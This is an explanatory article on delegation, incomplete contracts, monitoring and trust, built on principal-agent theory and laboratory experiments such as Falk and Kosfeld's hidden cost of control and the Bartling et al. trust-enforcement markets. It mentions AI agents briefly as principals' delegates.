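# Trust, oversight and written contracts when work is delegated to people and to AI agents

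## Delegation, contracts, monitoring and trust: the basic ideas

Delegation means handing a task to someone else and bearing the consequences. For example, an owner hires a builder, a parliament leaves the details of a law to an agency, or a company lets a software agent place its orders. The party that hands over the task is the *principal* and the party that carries it out is the *agent*, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, also uses "principal" for whoever an AI system acts for and answers to. Most of the theory starts from the fact that a principal usually delegates because she lacks the time or skill to do the work, which also makes her a poor judge of it.

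*Hidden action* is conduct that the principal cannot observe. *Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020) gives the example of a driver who becomes reckless after buying insurance. *Hidden information* is something the agent knows, about the task or about itself, that the principal does not. For example, smokers have more reason than others to buy health insurance, and the insurer may not know who smokes. Inspecting the work or paying for results can work against hidden action, while hidden information calls for better selection or an informant. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes how the theory of elections moved from hidden action to hidden information. Early models treated all politicians as equally prone to laziness, so voters used re-election to reward effort. Later models assume that politicians differ and that voters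 mainly use elections to sort the good from the bad.

This matters only when the principal and the agent want different things, which is common because the agent makes the effort and the principal gets most of the benefit. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, add that an agent may favour a project for its private perks or because it helps his career. They measure the overlap of interests as the fraction, between 0 and 1, of her best possible profit that the principal can expect when the agent's preferred project is chosen.

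### What a contract leaves open

The obvious remedy is to write down what the agent must do. A *formal contract* is a written agreement that an outside party, usually a court, can at least partly enforce. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), contracts help people cooperate and trust each other when they otherwise might not. But almost every real contract is an *incomplete contract*, one that leaves some situations or aspects of the work unsettled or impossible to check. Tirole (1999) says that many contracts are vague about key features or omit them, and thinks almost every economist would agree.

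In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can list in advance which ones will matter. Ten years later, the impurity that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't rule it out. Because the plant has no other supplier nearby, the mine's owner can deliver high-ash coal or demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal. A plant owner who foresees this may instead build halfway between several mines and pay more for transport.

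When a contract has a gap, somebody still has to decide what to do. Hart and Sanford Grossman called the right to do so the *residual control right* and identified it with ownership. The mine's owner chooses which coal to dig because no clause takes that choice away. Contracts between American governments and private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, work and education in some detail. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that these contracts leave open the use of force and the quality of the guards, so a company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaching its contract. Even a very long text can leave gaps. The Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, ran to over 2,400 pages but did not settle who pays for contraception. As Magazinnik notes, the Department of Health and Human Services settled that with its own rule.

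A contract can also fail when both parties know the facts. Something is *observable* if both parties can see it, and *verifiable* if they can prove it to a court. A restaurant owner and her cook may both know that he made tonight's sauce carelessly, but neither could prove it in court. On the usual view, a contract can base pay and penalties only on what is verifiable.

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that, in theory, the line between what the parties can see and what they can prove is less firm than it looks. In Hart's version of their scheme, the mine's manager announces her cost, say 16. If the plant challenges her and claims that it is 10, she pays a large fine and gets an offer to supply at the midpoint, 13. A manager whose true cost is 10 gains by accepting, which exposes her lie. A manager whose true cost is 16 would lose money by accepting, so she refuses, and the plant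 pays a fine for the false challenge. The manager foresees this and tells the truth at the start. Hart knows of nobody who has used such a scheme, so in practice the gap between seeing and proving remains. He takes this lack of use as a sign that people are not fully rational, and he concedes that economists still have no tractable, widely agreed theory of incomplete contracts.

### When a selfish agent complies

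Suppose a builder can save 20 by thinning the concrete. An inspector catches him with probability *p*, and he then loses 50 in fines, withheld pay or lost orders. He keeps the 20 either way, so cutting corners brings him 20 − 50*p* on average. A builder who cares only about money, and who values a gamble at its average, does the job properly only if

50*p* ≥ 20, that is, *p* ≥ 0.4.

In general, the threshold for *p* is the gain from cheating divided by the loss from being caught. At *p* = 0.25, the builder cheats and expects to be 7.5 better off. Doubling the loss to 100 would keep him honest by lowering the threshold to 0.2. Doubling *p* to 0.5 would also keep him honest. If the loss were only 15, he would cheat even if he were certain to be caught.

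If the same builder is given a ten-page code of good practice, but inspectors come no more often and nobody can take more from him than before, neither side of the inequality changes, so he has no new reason to act differently. This is the baseline for judging any written specification, meaning any text about what the agent should do, enforceable or not.

Plenty of people are unlike this builder. A *reciprocal agent* answers good treatment with more effort even when nothing forces it out of him. Let *s* be the share of such agents among the builders an owner might hire, and suppose that she treats them all well and cannot tell them apart. Sound work is worth 100 to her, thin concrete 40, and the fee is 70. With *p* at 0.25 the selfish builders cheat and the reciprocal ones don't, so hiring brings her, leaving fines aside,

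100*s* + 40(1 − *s*) − 70 = 60*s* − 30.

She gains only if *s* is above one half, but she can only estimate *s*. In this model, that estimate is her *trust*, meaning her belief that the agent will act well where he could profit by not doing so. An owner who estimates *s* at 0.7 hires a builder, and one who estimates it at 0.4 does not, even if both face the same builders. Her trust can be too high or too low. The builder can also trust the owner, as when he starts work before he is paid. When each trusts the other, the trust is mutual.

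Puranam and Vanneste, in *Trust and Governance*, define trust in nearly the same way, as the expectation that a partner will not behave opportunistically even when the victim could not detect it. They think "assurance" is a better label for good conduct that rests on the value of future business, which is the basis of what economists call relational contracts. In the builder's case, the 50 already includes that motive in the form of lost orders.

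### What an unenforced text can still do

A text that no court will enforce can matter in three ways, and only one of them touches the builder's sum.

A written contract can coordinate people's work. If the builder and the electrician both want the ducts and the cables to meet, any clear drawing will do, and neither gains by departing from it, so no penalty is needed. Puranam and Vanneste note that in much adaptation inside organisations, agreeing on something is likewise better than failing to agree, and rules guide people towards one answer. But the drawing alone won't hold the builder to its requirements for the concrete, because there the builder does gain by departing from them.

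A text can also state a norm, from which a reciprocal agent learns what counts as good work and both sides learn what they may fairly expect. Hart and John Moore built a theory on this idea, in which a contract signed under competition sets what each party feels entitled to, and a party who later feels short-changed retaliates by performing slightly worse within the terms. Hart tested the theory in the laboratory with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder. Buyers chose between a fixed price, which competition among sellers pushed down to about 10, and a range from about 10 to 16 within which the buyer would set the price later. After the trade, sellers could harm the buyer at a small cost to themselves, which a selfish seller would never do. Sellers rarely did this under the fixed price, although they earned next to nothing. Under the range, they did it fairly often when costs were low, although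 buyers then paid more than 10. The price terms were binding, so the experiment did not test an unenforced text, but it suggests that written terms can change conduct that nobody enforces.

The third use is as evidence. Hart describes a seller who keeps the buyer's signed offer and produces it in a dispute, because without it the delivery would be taken for a gift. Even when no court is involved, an auditor, a journalist or the next customer can compare the finished slab with the drawing. That can raise *p* or the loss that follows, and so influence the selfish builder, provided that someone checks and someone who matters to him cares about the result.

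### Police patrols and fire alarms

Someone has to do the checking that determines *p*. In *top-down monitoring*, the principal checks the work or sends auditors to check it. In *bottom-up oversight*, the checks and pressure come from the people the work is supposed to benefit, such as villagers, patients or parents.

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, drew a similar distinction in how the United States Congress oversees federal agencies. In "police patrols", as Magazinnik summarises them, members look for problems directly by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups access to information and standing to sue, and waits for complaints. Members who want re-election should prefer alarms, because other people spend the time and money on watching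 agencies and members can take credit for fixing what their constituents care about. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress's apparent neglect of oversight was a preference for this form, which takes less of its own effort. However, Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, found that oversight hearings, a police-patrol method, have a sizeable effect on what agencies do.

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) compares monitoring an agent directly with relying on an informant. Direct monitoring takes time and defeats the division of labour that made delegation attractive. An informant saves the principal that time but may mislead her. Anyone who reports to her has the opportunity to lie, so she needs to know something about the informant's motives. If she cannot tell the agent's helpful actions from harmful ones, her power to reward and punish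 is useless, and delegation amounts to abdication.

Later work, much of it collected by Cameron and Gordon, found more problems with alarms. Students complain about a teaching assistant's unexpectedly low grades but never about unexpectedly high ones. Clients of an agency likewise report a benefit refused but not one granted in error. An informant with extreme views may sound the alarm so often that the principal stops listening. Because informed citizens benefit everyone else, each is tempted to leave the work to others. In elections, a challenger's alarm helps voters only if they can check it with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent can call it fake.

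Fire alarms and bottom-up oversight only partly overlap. A fire alarm goes to a principal who can punish, whereas villagers may have nobody to call, or may put pressure on the builder themselves. When villagers depend on a distant ministry, *p* is the product of three rates. If they notice thin concrete in 80 per cent of cases, report half of what they notice, and the ministry acts on half of the reports, then *p* is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, half the level needed to keep the builder honest. Better-informed villagers could raise *p* to 0.25 at most if the other two rates stayed the same.

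### Formal and real authority

A principal can also vary how much the agent may decide. Aghion and Tirole separate *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In their model the agent looks into possible projects and proposes one, and the principal may overrule him. She picks her own favourite if she has learned enough to judge, and otherwise does best to approve his proposal, since her own pick might be worse. The agent's choice therefore prevails whenever he is informed and she is not. If he is informed in eight cases out of ten and she in five, his choice prevails in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent of cases. If other duties leave her informed in only one case out of ten, the share rises to 72 per cent, though her formal authority has not changed.

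She may gain from this, because the agent's research benefits him only when she does not overrule it, so the more closely she looks, the less he bothers to find out. Giving him the formal right to decide as well makes her promise not to interfere credible, but she loses control over which project goes ahead. Sean Gailmard and John Patty reached a related result for civil servants, in a model that Magazinnik teaches. Where government cannot pay extra for expertise, officials acquire it only if it gives them discretion, and those who do have strong policy views of their own.

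### Complements and substitutes

Two things are *complements* if each works better with more of the other, and *substitutes* if each makes the other less needed. In the owner's case, inspections and reciprocal builders are substitutes. Suppose that extra inspections would raise *p* from 0.25 to 0.4 and make every selfish builder honest. If half the builders are reciprocal, the inspections raise the value of hiring from 0 to 30. If nine in ten are reciprocal, they raise it from 24 to 30, a gain of only 6. At a cost of 10, the inspections are worth buying for an owner who expects half the builders to be reciprocal, but not for one who expects nine in ten.

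An extra contract clause can also be worth more where trust is high, because every clause is somewhat ambiguous. Puranam and Vanneste point out that partners who distrust each other will exploit the ambiguity, while partners who trust each other use the same clause as a starting point for sensible adjustment. But the contract may also reduce trust, because the partner reads it as a sign of suspicion or because good behaviour is credited to the contract and not to the person. Monitoring carries a similar risk, the *hidden cost of control*, which is the voluntary effort lost because the agent is controlled. Since a contract can both work better with trust and reduce it, a correlation between long contracts and high trust does not show which effect is at work. Among the studies that Puranam and Vanneste review, some found a positive correlation, some a negative one and some none.

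Four questions help to separate these effects in any case of delegation. What did the parties write down, and could anyone enforce it? Who watched the work, and what could they do about what they saw? Who trusted whom, and did anyone measure that trust or only infer it from behaviour? Did the chance of detection change, or the penalty, the agent's freedom to decide, the share of willing agents, or only the written terms? Reforms tend to change several of these at once, and a better result then cannot be credited to any one change unless a comparison group received that change alone.

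## When a minimum requirement lowers effort: the control experiment of Falk and Kosfeld

In the builder example, extra inspections made the selfish builders honest and, by assumption, left the reciprocal ones working as before. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested that assumption in a laboratory game with students in Zurich and published the results in 2006. Many willing agents gave less once the principal set a minimum, and when the minimum was low, the principal lost more from them than she gained from the selfish ones. Later experimenters have found the same reaction, though usually weaker, and it can disappear when the agent has a reason to accept the minimum.

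### The game and the usual predictions

Two strangers play a game once, anonymously. The agent starts with 120 points and the principal with none. The agent gives up *x* points and keeps the rest, and the principal receives 2*x*. Giving points stands for effort, which is worth more to the principal than it takes from the agent. Before the agent decides how much to give, the principal chooses whether to impose a minimum. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game, and 418 students took part in total. The rules of the game enforced the minimum, so the agent could not give less and the principal did not have to check.

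Each agent named two amounts in advance, one if the principal left him free and one if she imposed the minimum. Her decision determined which amount counted. This let Falk and Kosfeld see how each agent reacted, not only how two groups differed on average. They also ran a version in which agents learned the principal's decision before choosing, and the results were the same.

A selfish agent gives nothing when there is no minimum and exactly the minimum when there is one, so a minimum of 10 brings the principal 20 points. An agent who cares about fairness may give much more. If he wants both players to end up equal, he gives 40, which leaves each of them with 80. He can still give 40 under a minimum of 5, 10 or 20, so he should give that amount with or without the minimum. The principal then gains from the selfish agents and loses nothing from the fair ones, so she should always impose the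 minimum.

Some theories of fairness also take intentions into account, so that people repay kindness. Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010), in *Hidden Costs of Control*, point out that even these theories rule out an equilibrium in which the principal leaves the agent free and the agent rewards the principal for it. In an ordinary trust game, the player who trusts makes the other one richer, and the other can return the favour, but a principal who only refrains from setting a minimum does not make the agent richer.

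### What the agents and principals did

| Minimum | Mean given by free agents | Mean given under the minimum | Agents who gave less under the minimum | Principals who left the agent free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 64% | 74% |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 57% | 71% |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 42% | about half |

With a minimum of 5, the principal's average income fell from about 50 points to 24. A fifth of the agents gave more under the minimum, mostly people who would otherwise have given very little, and 16 per cent gave the same amount either way. The rest had been generous when free, giving 32 points on average, and cut this to 10. With a minimum of 20, the difference in average income was not statistically significant.

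Most principals seem to have anticipated this, since about three quarters of them chose not to impose the minimum when it was 5 or 10. Those who imposed it expected to receive less than those who did not. However, principals stated their expectations after choosing, and Ploner and colleagues warn that people may give such answers only to justify their choice, so we can't conclude that pessimism led them to impose the minimum.

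### Why a higher minimum did less harm

*Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) distinguishes two effects of a minimum. The *direct effect* is the gain from agents who would otherwise have given less than the minimum. The *indirect effect* is any further change in what agents give. The paper uses the term hidden costs when the indirect effect is negative and so works against the direct effect.

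A simplified population shows how the balance depends on the size of the minimum. Suppose that a share *h* of the agents gives 32 points when free but only the minimum *m* when the principal imposes it, and that all the others are selfish. Imposing the minimum then changes the average gift by

(1 − *h*)*m* − *h*(32 − *m*) = *m* − 32*h*.

If half the agents are the resentful kind, average effort changes by −11 for a minimum of 5, −6 for a minimum of 10 and +4 for a minimum of 20. The changes in the experiment were −12.9, −5.5 and −1.3. A minimum of 5 raises average effort only if fewer than 16 per cent of the agents resent it this strongly; for a minimum of 20, the threshold is 63 per cent.

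So a higher minimum makes selfish agents give more and limits how far resentful agents can cut what they give. It also prevents some agents from showing resentment, because somebody who would freely have given 15 cannot give less than that under a minimum of 20. This may partly explain why the share of agents who gave less fell from 64 to 42 per cent, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that people mind a strict limit less than a lax one.

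The problem for a principal is therefore a weak rule, one that prohibits only the worst conduct and leaves most of the effort to the agent's good will. By imposing it, she offends the agents who would have done far more than it requires and gets little from the rest.

### A minimum that the principal did not choose

Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which a minimum of 10 applied from the start and the principal had no say in it. The agent had the same choices as when a principal imposed the minimum, from 10 to 120, and each gift had the same value, but the negative effect of the minimum disappeared.

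This comparison separates the effect of the limit from the effect of the decision to set it. The agents were reacting to the other player's choice to restrict them when she didn't have to. If they had disliked limits in general, or had taken the number 10 as a hint about how much people normally give, they should have given less here too. Falk and Kosfeld concluded that agents read the minimum as a sign of distrust.

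That still leaves open why a sign of distrust should make anyone give less. The agent might want to punish the principal for an insult. Schnedler and Vadovic propose something milder, in which he only adjusts to what she seems to expect. Their agent feels guilty when he falls short of the amount μ that he thinks she expects. If he gives less than μ, his utility is

120 − *x* − 2θ(μ − *x*),

where θ measures how easily he feels guilt. Each extra point costs him 1 and spares him 2θ of guilt, so if θ is above one half he gives exactly μ. Say he believes that a principal who leaves him free expects 30 points and that one who sets a minimum of 10 expects no more than 10. He gives 30 to the first and 10 to the second, without any wish to hurt her.

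Other economists have proposed that agents infer from a control something about the principal's character, or about what other people regard as normal behaviour. These accounts are hard to distinguish using only the averages, because in all of them agents learn something from the principal's decision but nothing from a minimum imposed from outside.

In another version of the experiment, the principal also paid the agent a wage. Agents put in more effort when the wage was higher, as they usually do, but the increase was smaller when the principal set a minimum. An employer who sets a minimum may therefore get less extra effort by paying generously.

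### The repetitions in Jena and Trento

Ploner and colleagues repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 three times, twice in Jena in eastern Germany and once in Trento in northern Italy, with 364 students in all. They used Falk and Kosfeld's instructions and software with only small changes. About 60 per cent of the students in Trento and in the second Jena sample studied business or economics, while the first Jena sample was more evenly mixed.

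| Sample | Minimum | Mean given by free agents | Mean given under the minimum | Agents who gave less under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jena, mixed subjects of study | 5 | 16.7 | 13.8 | 40% |
| | 10 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 28% |
| Trento | 5 | 11.2 | 12.1 | 29% |
| | 10 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 23% |
| Jena, mostly business and economics | 5 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 41% |
| | 10 | 16.0 | 13.8 | 45% |

Some agents in every sample gave less under the minimum, so the reaction is real, but its size varies between samples. In the three samples combined, with each agent counted equally, a minimum of 5 lowers the average gift by 2.4 points, from 16.3 to 13.9, and a minimum of 10 raises it by half a point. In Zurich, the same minimums lowered it by 12.9 and 5.5 points. Adding the Zurich agents to the pool brings the reductions to 7.0 and 2.1 points, though the samples differ so much that this average describes none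 of them well.

Much of the gap comes from how much the agents gave when they were unrestricted. Students in the first Jena sample gave significantly less than the Zurich students when there was no minimum, and about the same when there was one. A minimum can't lower the contribution of an agent who was going to give nothing, so a principal who faces mostly selfish agents risks little by imposing one. The principals in Jena apparently understood this. In the mixed sample, half of them imposed the minimum of 5 and 83 per cent the minimum of 10, compared with 26 and 29 per cent in Zurich.

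Why the Zurich students were so different is unclear. Referees suggested that students in formerly communist eastern Germany might mind authority less than the Swiss, citing the region's low score for self-expression in the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. Italy scores more than twice as high, so on this theory the hidden costs should have been larger in Trento than in Jena, but they were smaller. The students' fields of study did not reliably explain the difference either. Ploner and colleagues conclude that the original result came from the particular people in Falk and Kosfeld's sample, but they could find out only that those people were students, so their conclusion does not explain why the sample was different.

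Falk and Kosfeld also argue that a game between strangers should produce only a small effect. Research in psychology suggests that people are used to control from a distant superior and expect more freedom from one they work with closely. If that is right, the anonymous game may understate how much a minimum would lower effort in a small workshop where the owner knows everyone.

Falk and Kosfeld also ran the game with no money at stake, which matters for anyone who studies control by asking people about it. They gave 228 other students in Jena a flat 10 euros whatever they chose. A minimum of 5 lowered the average gift from 21.4 to 16.8 points, and a minimum of 10 lowered it from 27.8 to 20.6. Students in the three paid repetitions also answered questions about imaginary workplaces, and they reported much the same loss of motivation under a controlling boss as the Zurich students had. People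 seem to object to control more strongly in hypothetical cases than when their choice affects how much money they keep.

### When agents accept a limit

Schnedler and Vadovic suspected that agents would mind a minimum less if they regarded it as *legitimate*. They drew on the example of Verizon, an American telephone company that reserved the right in its code of conduct to search employees' computers, desks and bags. The code applied to all employees and justified the searches by the need to protect employees and company property. From this example, they reasoned that control might be acceptable if either it does not single out one agent or it protects something that already belongs to the principal.

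They tested both in Mannheim with the minimum of 10. In their version of the original game, the agents' reaction cost the principal about 7 points and the direct effect brought her about 8. Here too, the hidden cost did not outweigh the benefit, and the minimum made no significant difference to her payoff. About 37 per cent of agents gave less under the minimum.

In the second version, the principal had an even chance of facing a computer program that always gave as little as it could. She had to decide whether to set a minimum without knowing if her partner was human. A minimum now clearly made sense as protection against the program, so a human agent had no reason to take it personally. Only 9 per cent of human agents gave less when the principal set a minimum. The hidden cost fell to about 2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

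The third version kept every possible pair of incomes from the original game and changed only the description. The principal now started with 20 points, and an agent left free could take up to 10 points for himself. If he took all 10, she would be left with none. The minimum only prevented this taking. In this version, 11 per cent of agents gave less under the minimum. The average indirect effect was positive, at about 6 points, but only because of one agent who gave the maximum under control and nothing otherwise. Without him it was slightly negative, though the hidden cost was still significantly lower than in the original game. A fairness theory that looks only at final incomes cannot explain why the description should matter.

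The guilt model fits these results, but it explains less than it seems to. Schnedler and Vadovic define control as legitimate when the agent thinks the principal expects at least as much from him under control as without it. Since their agent always gives what he thinks she expects, it follows almost directly that legitimate control doesn't make him give less. The model doesn't predict which controls people will see as legitimate. That prediction comes from the two conditions about singling out and property, and the experiment is evidence for those conditions.

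A simpler explanation is that a minimum everyone expects may offend agents less, whether or not they think it legitimate, because imposing it reveals little about the principal. All 33 agents in the version with the computer program expected the principal to impose the minimum, compared with 28 of 32 in the original version. The practical advice for a company would be similar under either explanation: a rule that applies to everyone, and that everyone expects, reveals little about what the boss thinks of any one employee.

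It also seems to matter whether the agent has a say. In *Finding the Hidden Cost of Control*, Kessler and Leider studied a game in which the two players could first reach an informal agreement. They found the hidden cost again when the principal alone could impose a minimum on the agent. The cost disappeared when the minimum bound both players, and the minimum raised effort when both had to consent to it. People's habits as principals also helped predict how they reacted as agents. The published version, *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control* (2016), makes the more cautious claim that agents withhold effort only when control is imposed unilaterally.

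Their result is hard to explain by distrust alone. A principal who proposes a minimum for both sides may well distrust her partner, yet he does not hold it against her. He may care that she accepts the same limit, or that she asked instead of imposing it. A negotiated contract has both features, unlike a work rule that an employer announces. Much of the evidence that minimum requirements lower effort concerns one-sided rules, so it would be a mistake to apply it to written contracts in general.

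### Does trust in the authority soften the reaction?

In all these games, the agent reacts when the principal appears not to trust him. His own trust in her hardly matters, since he knows nothing about her and she can do nothing further to him. Outside the laboratory, it might matter a good deal. An employee who trusts his manager may assume there is a good reason for a new check, while one who doesn't may see it as harassment.

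Katrin Schmelz, who had worked on the repetitions in Jena and Trento, studied this during the Covid-19 pandemic, with the German government as principal and citizens as agents. *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies* (Schmelz, 2020) used a survey of 4,799 people towards the end of Germany's first lockdown. Respondents said how far they would support a measure if it was voluntary and how far if the government enforced it. Schmelz calls a person control-averse if their support is lower under enforcement. As with the two amounts in the laboratory game, each person gives both answers, so being generally agreeable or disagreeable does not produce a difference between the two.

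The reaction was rare for masks but common for vaccination and for a contact-tracing app on people's phones. Schmelz (2021), in *Are compulsory COVID-19 containment policies more likely to be supported than voluntary*, adds that the app and vaccination are also difficult to enforce. The state depends on people's good will where it cannot easily compel them, and the threat of compulsion reduced that good will most for these two measures. The weak minimum in the game was similar, because it gained the principal little compared with what it cost her.

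People who trusted the government and the information it provided were less likely to be control-averse, as were people who had lived in East Germany. This gives some support to the referees' idea that life under a communist state makes people more tolerant of control, but that idea can hardly explain the results from Jena. The students there were about 24 on average in a 2010 paper, so they were small children when East Germany ended.

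Trusting people may see enforcement as legitimate, which would explain the link with trust. But Schmelz measured trust and did not vary it, so the survey cannot fully separate the effect of trusting the government from the effect of favouring vaccination. People who trust the government may also be more convinced that a vaccine is safe and useful, and someone who badly wants to be vaccinated has little reason to care whether it is compulsory.

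A second limitation is that the answers were hypothetical. No vaccine was available to the public at the time, so refusing had no consequences. In the Jena game, people also reacted more strongly to control when they received a flat fee whatever they chose than when they played for real money. The share of people who said they would resist compulsion is therefore probably higher than the share who would have done so. The comparison between trusting and distrustful people is more reliable, unless distrustful people exaggerate their resistance more than trusting people do.

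Even a reaction much smaller than the one respondents stated could matter. Naked Capitalism's *How Policies Affect Beliefs and Preferences* (2021) describes a panel of 2,653 Germans who were asked in the spring of 2020 and again in the autumn how willing they would be to get vaccinated. They answered on a five-point scale, once for a strong government recommendation and once for a mandate with checks. In follow-up work that Schmelz co-wrote, willingness also depends on how many others have already been vaccinated and whether they did it voluntarily.

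A small drop in willingness can make a vaccination target much harder to reach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is 75 people in every 100, that 65 would take the vaccine voluntarily, and that only 55 would take it willingly once it is compulsory. The 10-point drop doubles the gap between willing people and the target from 10 to 20, and the government must now fill that gap by vaccinating unwilling people. Voluntary vaccinations may also persuade others to get vaccinated, and an early mandate would lose some of that effect.

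Other research on the pandemic supports the related claim that people who trust their government comply more. *Trust as state capacity* (2022) reports this from an international values survey and from data on voluntary compliance in the United Kingdom. In *Who Do You Trust?*, Goldstein and Wiedemann used mobile-phone data from American counties to measure how stay-at-home orders affected movement. The orders reduced movement significantly, and the differences between counties suggest that trust and party loyalty played a part. These studies have the advantage of looking at behaviour, but they don't show whether trust softens people's resentment of orders. Trusting citizens might comply more with both recommendations and orders, and still resent orders as much as anyone else. Testing this requires knowing what the same people would do under each, and so far Schmelz has only what they said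 they would do.

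## When promises become enforceable: an experimental market that varied trust and contracts

*The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that changed trust, whereas Schmelz could only measure people's trust in their government. The researchers made some principals optimistic about agents and others pessimistic, and separately varied how far the parties could rely on their contracts. Optimism made no difference when nobody had to keep a promise. It helped for a while when the principal's wage offer was binding. When principals could also recognise agents they had hired before, it helped more and the benefit lasted until the final periods, so trust and enforcement were complements over this range. With still more information about agents, however, pessimistic markets did as well as optimistic ones had done,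 so enforcement could also replace trust.

### How the market worked

Each market had seven principals and ten agents, who traded for 15 periods. A principal offered a wage between 1 and 100 points and asked for an effort between 1 and 9. She could hire only one agent per period, so at least three agents were always out of work and received 5 points each.

The principal never saw the agent's effort. She saw only whether the work turned out to be worth 100 points or 10, and each point of effort added 10 percentage points to the chance of 100. On average, an effort of *e* was therefore worth 10 + 9*e* points to her. The agent's own cost, *c*(*e*), rose from 0 at the lowest effort to 15 at the highest. The *gains from trade* are what the two earn together beyond the 5 points that the agent would have had anyway. The wage only moves points from one to the other, so it drops out:

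gains = 5 + 9*e* − *c*(*e*).

This gives 14 points at the lowest effort and 71 at the highest.

No outside party enforced the agent's side of the deal at any level of enforcement, so an agent could always choose any effort, whatever the contract asked for. Under weak enforcement, the wage was also only a promise. The principal decided what to pay at the same time as the agent decided how hard to work, and everyone's identification number changed each period, so nobody could recognise a former partner. Medium enforcement made the wage binding. Strong enforcement also made the identification numbers permanent, so a principal could return to an agent whose work had turned out well and avoid one whose work had not. Many people would call this last addition reputation rather than enforcement.

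To vary trust, Bartling and colleagues showed each principal a graph of how much effort agents in an older experiment had given at different wages. Principals in the optimistic group saw data from the market in which effort had risen most steeply with the wage, and those in the pessimistic group saw data from the market in which it had risen least. The instructions truthfully described the graph as an example from a past session, without claiming it was typical. Agents saw no graph and did not know the principals had seen one.

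The graphs changed principals' expectations as intended. Before trading began, optimistic principals expected more effort than pessimistic ones and expected effort to rise more steeply with the wage. These differences were similar at all three levels of enforcement. The optimistic principals' expectations were close to those of the agents, who had not seen the graphs, while the pessimistic principals expected less. The experiment therefore comes closer to comparing ordinary trust with damaged trust than ordinary trust with exceptional trust.

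### Results at each level of enforcement

| Enforcement | Principals | Mean wage paid | Mean effort | Gains from trade per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | pessimistic | 8.5 | 2.5 | 26 |
| | optimistic | 11.6 | 2.6 | 27 |
| Medium | pessimistic | 16.5 | 2.3 | 24 |
| | optimistic | 33.9 | 3.7 | 35 |
| Strong | pessimistic | 17.7 | 3.3 | 32 |
| | optimistic | 43.3 | 5.5 | 48 |

The last column applies the formula to the mean effort, which overstates the true average by less than 2 points because extra effort becomes more costly as effort rises. Moving from weak to strong enforcement adds about 6 points per deal when principals are pessimistic. Optimism adds about 1 point when enforcement is weak. Strong enforcement and optimism together add about 22 points.

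Under weak enforcement, promised wages rose above 50 points in the optimistic markets and above 40 in the pessimistic ones, while the wages principals paid fell below 10. Optimistic principals kept 13 per cent of their promises and pessimistic ones 11 per cent. Agents delivered the requested effort in 7 per cent of deals in the optimistic markets and 16 per cent in the pessimistic ones. Agents seem to have believed the promises a little at first, since they worked somewhat harder for higher promised wages in the first five periods (a correlation of 0.27). The correlation later fell to 0.08.

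Promises without enforcement worked better in another experiment, reported in *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006). Non-binding contracts guided behaviour there, especially early on, and produced more trade than contracts that were binding for some of the players. Those players moved one after the other, whereas both sides in the weak market moved at once, so an agent could not respond to what the principal had actually paid.

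Under medium enforcement, agents could count on their wage. Optimistic principals paid twice as much as pessimistic ones and got more effort, but they cut wages over time, and by the final period the difference in effort was not statistically significant. They had good reason to cut wages, because the agents' effort was only 1.4 higher, which was worth 12.6 points to the principals, while the higher wages cost them 17.4 points. Some agents responded to a high wage with an effort of about 7, but others accepted it and made the minimum effort.

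Under strong enforcement, optimistic principals used permanent numbers to tell these agents apart. They paid an average of 41 points when they first dealt with an agent and 50 when they sought him out again, compared with 13 and 27 for pessimistic principals. A bad result made optimistic principals 28 percentage points more likely not to seek the agent out in the next period. If they did seek him out again, it made them 16 percentage points more likely to lower his wage. This selection was effective, as effort was 6 or higher in 88 per cent of the deals with a wage above 50, leaving aside the last five periods.

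Effort fell in the last five periods. Bartling and colleagues then ran two markets for 25 periods, and effort stayed high for ten periods longer, so the fall was caused by the approaching end rather than a gradual loss of optimism. Evidently some agents had worked hard only to keep a good employer. Puranam and Vanneste would call this assurance, since it rests on the value of future business.

### How trust selects an equilibrium

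An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour in which people's expectations of each other are right and nobody can do better by changing only their own conduct. Some games have several equilibria, and people's initial expectations can determine which one they reach. Economists call this *equilibrium selection*. Bartling and colleagues explain their results by the number of equilibria at each level of enforcement.

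Under weak enforcement, the only equilibrium is low pay and low effort. A selfish principal keeps more by paying less, whatever effort the agent chooses. A reciprocal agent who foresees this expects no good treatment to reciprocate, so he does as little as a selfish agent. Trusting agents more would not lead the principal to pay more, even if she were certain that they were all reciprocal, because each agent chooses his effort before he knows his pay.

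Some invented numbers help with the other two cases. Suppose that a high wage is 40 and a low wage 10. Reciprocal agents answer the high wage with an effort of 7, and everyone else, at either wage, gives 1. The low wage then earns the principal 19 − 10 = 9 points. If a share *s* of the agents is reciprocal, the high wage earns her

10 + 9(1 + 6*s*) − 40 = 54*s* − 21,

which is more than 9 only if *s* is above 56 per cent. Let the true share be one half. In a single deal with a stranger, the high wage brings in 6 points and the low wage is better, so under medium enforcement there is again only one equilibrium. An optimist who believes that the share is 70 per cent will start with high wages, lose by it and gradually stop. This matches the fading effect in the medium markets.

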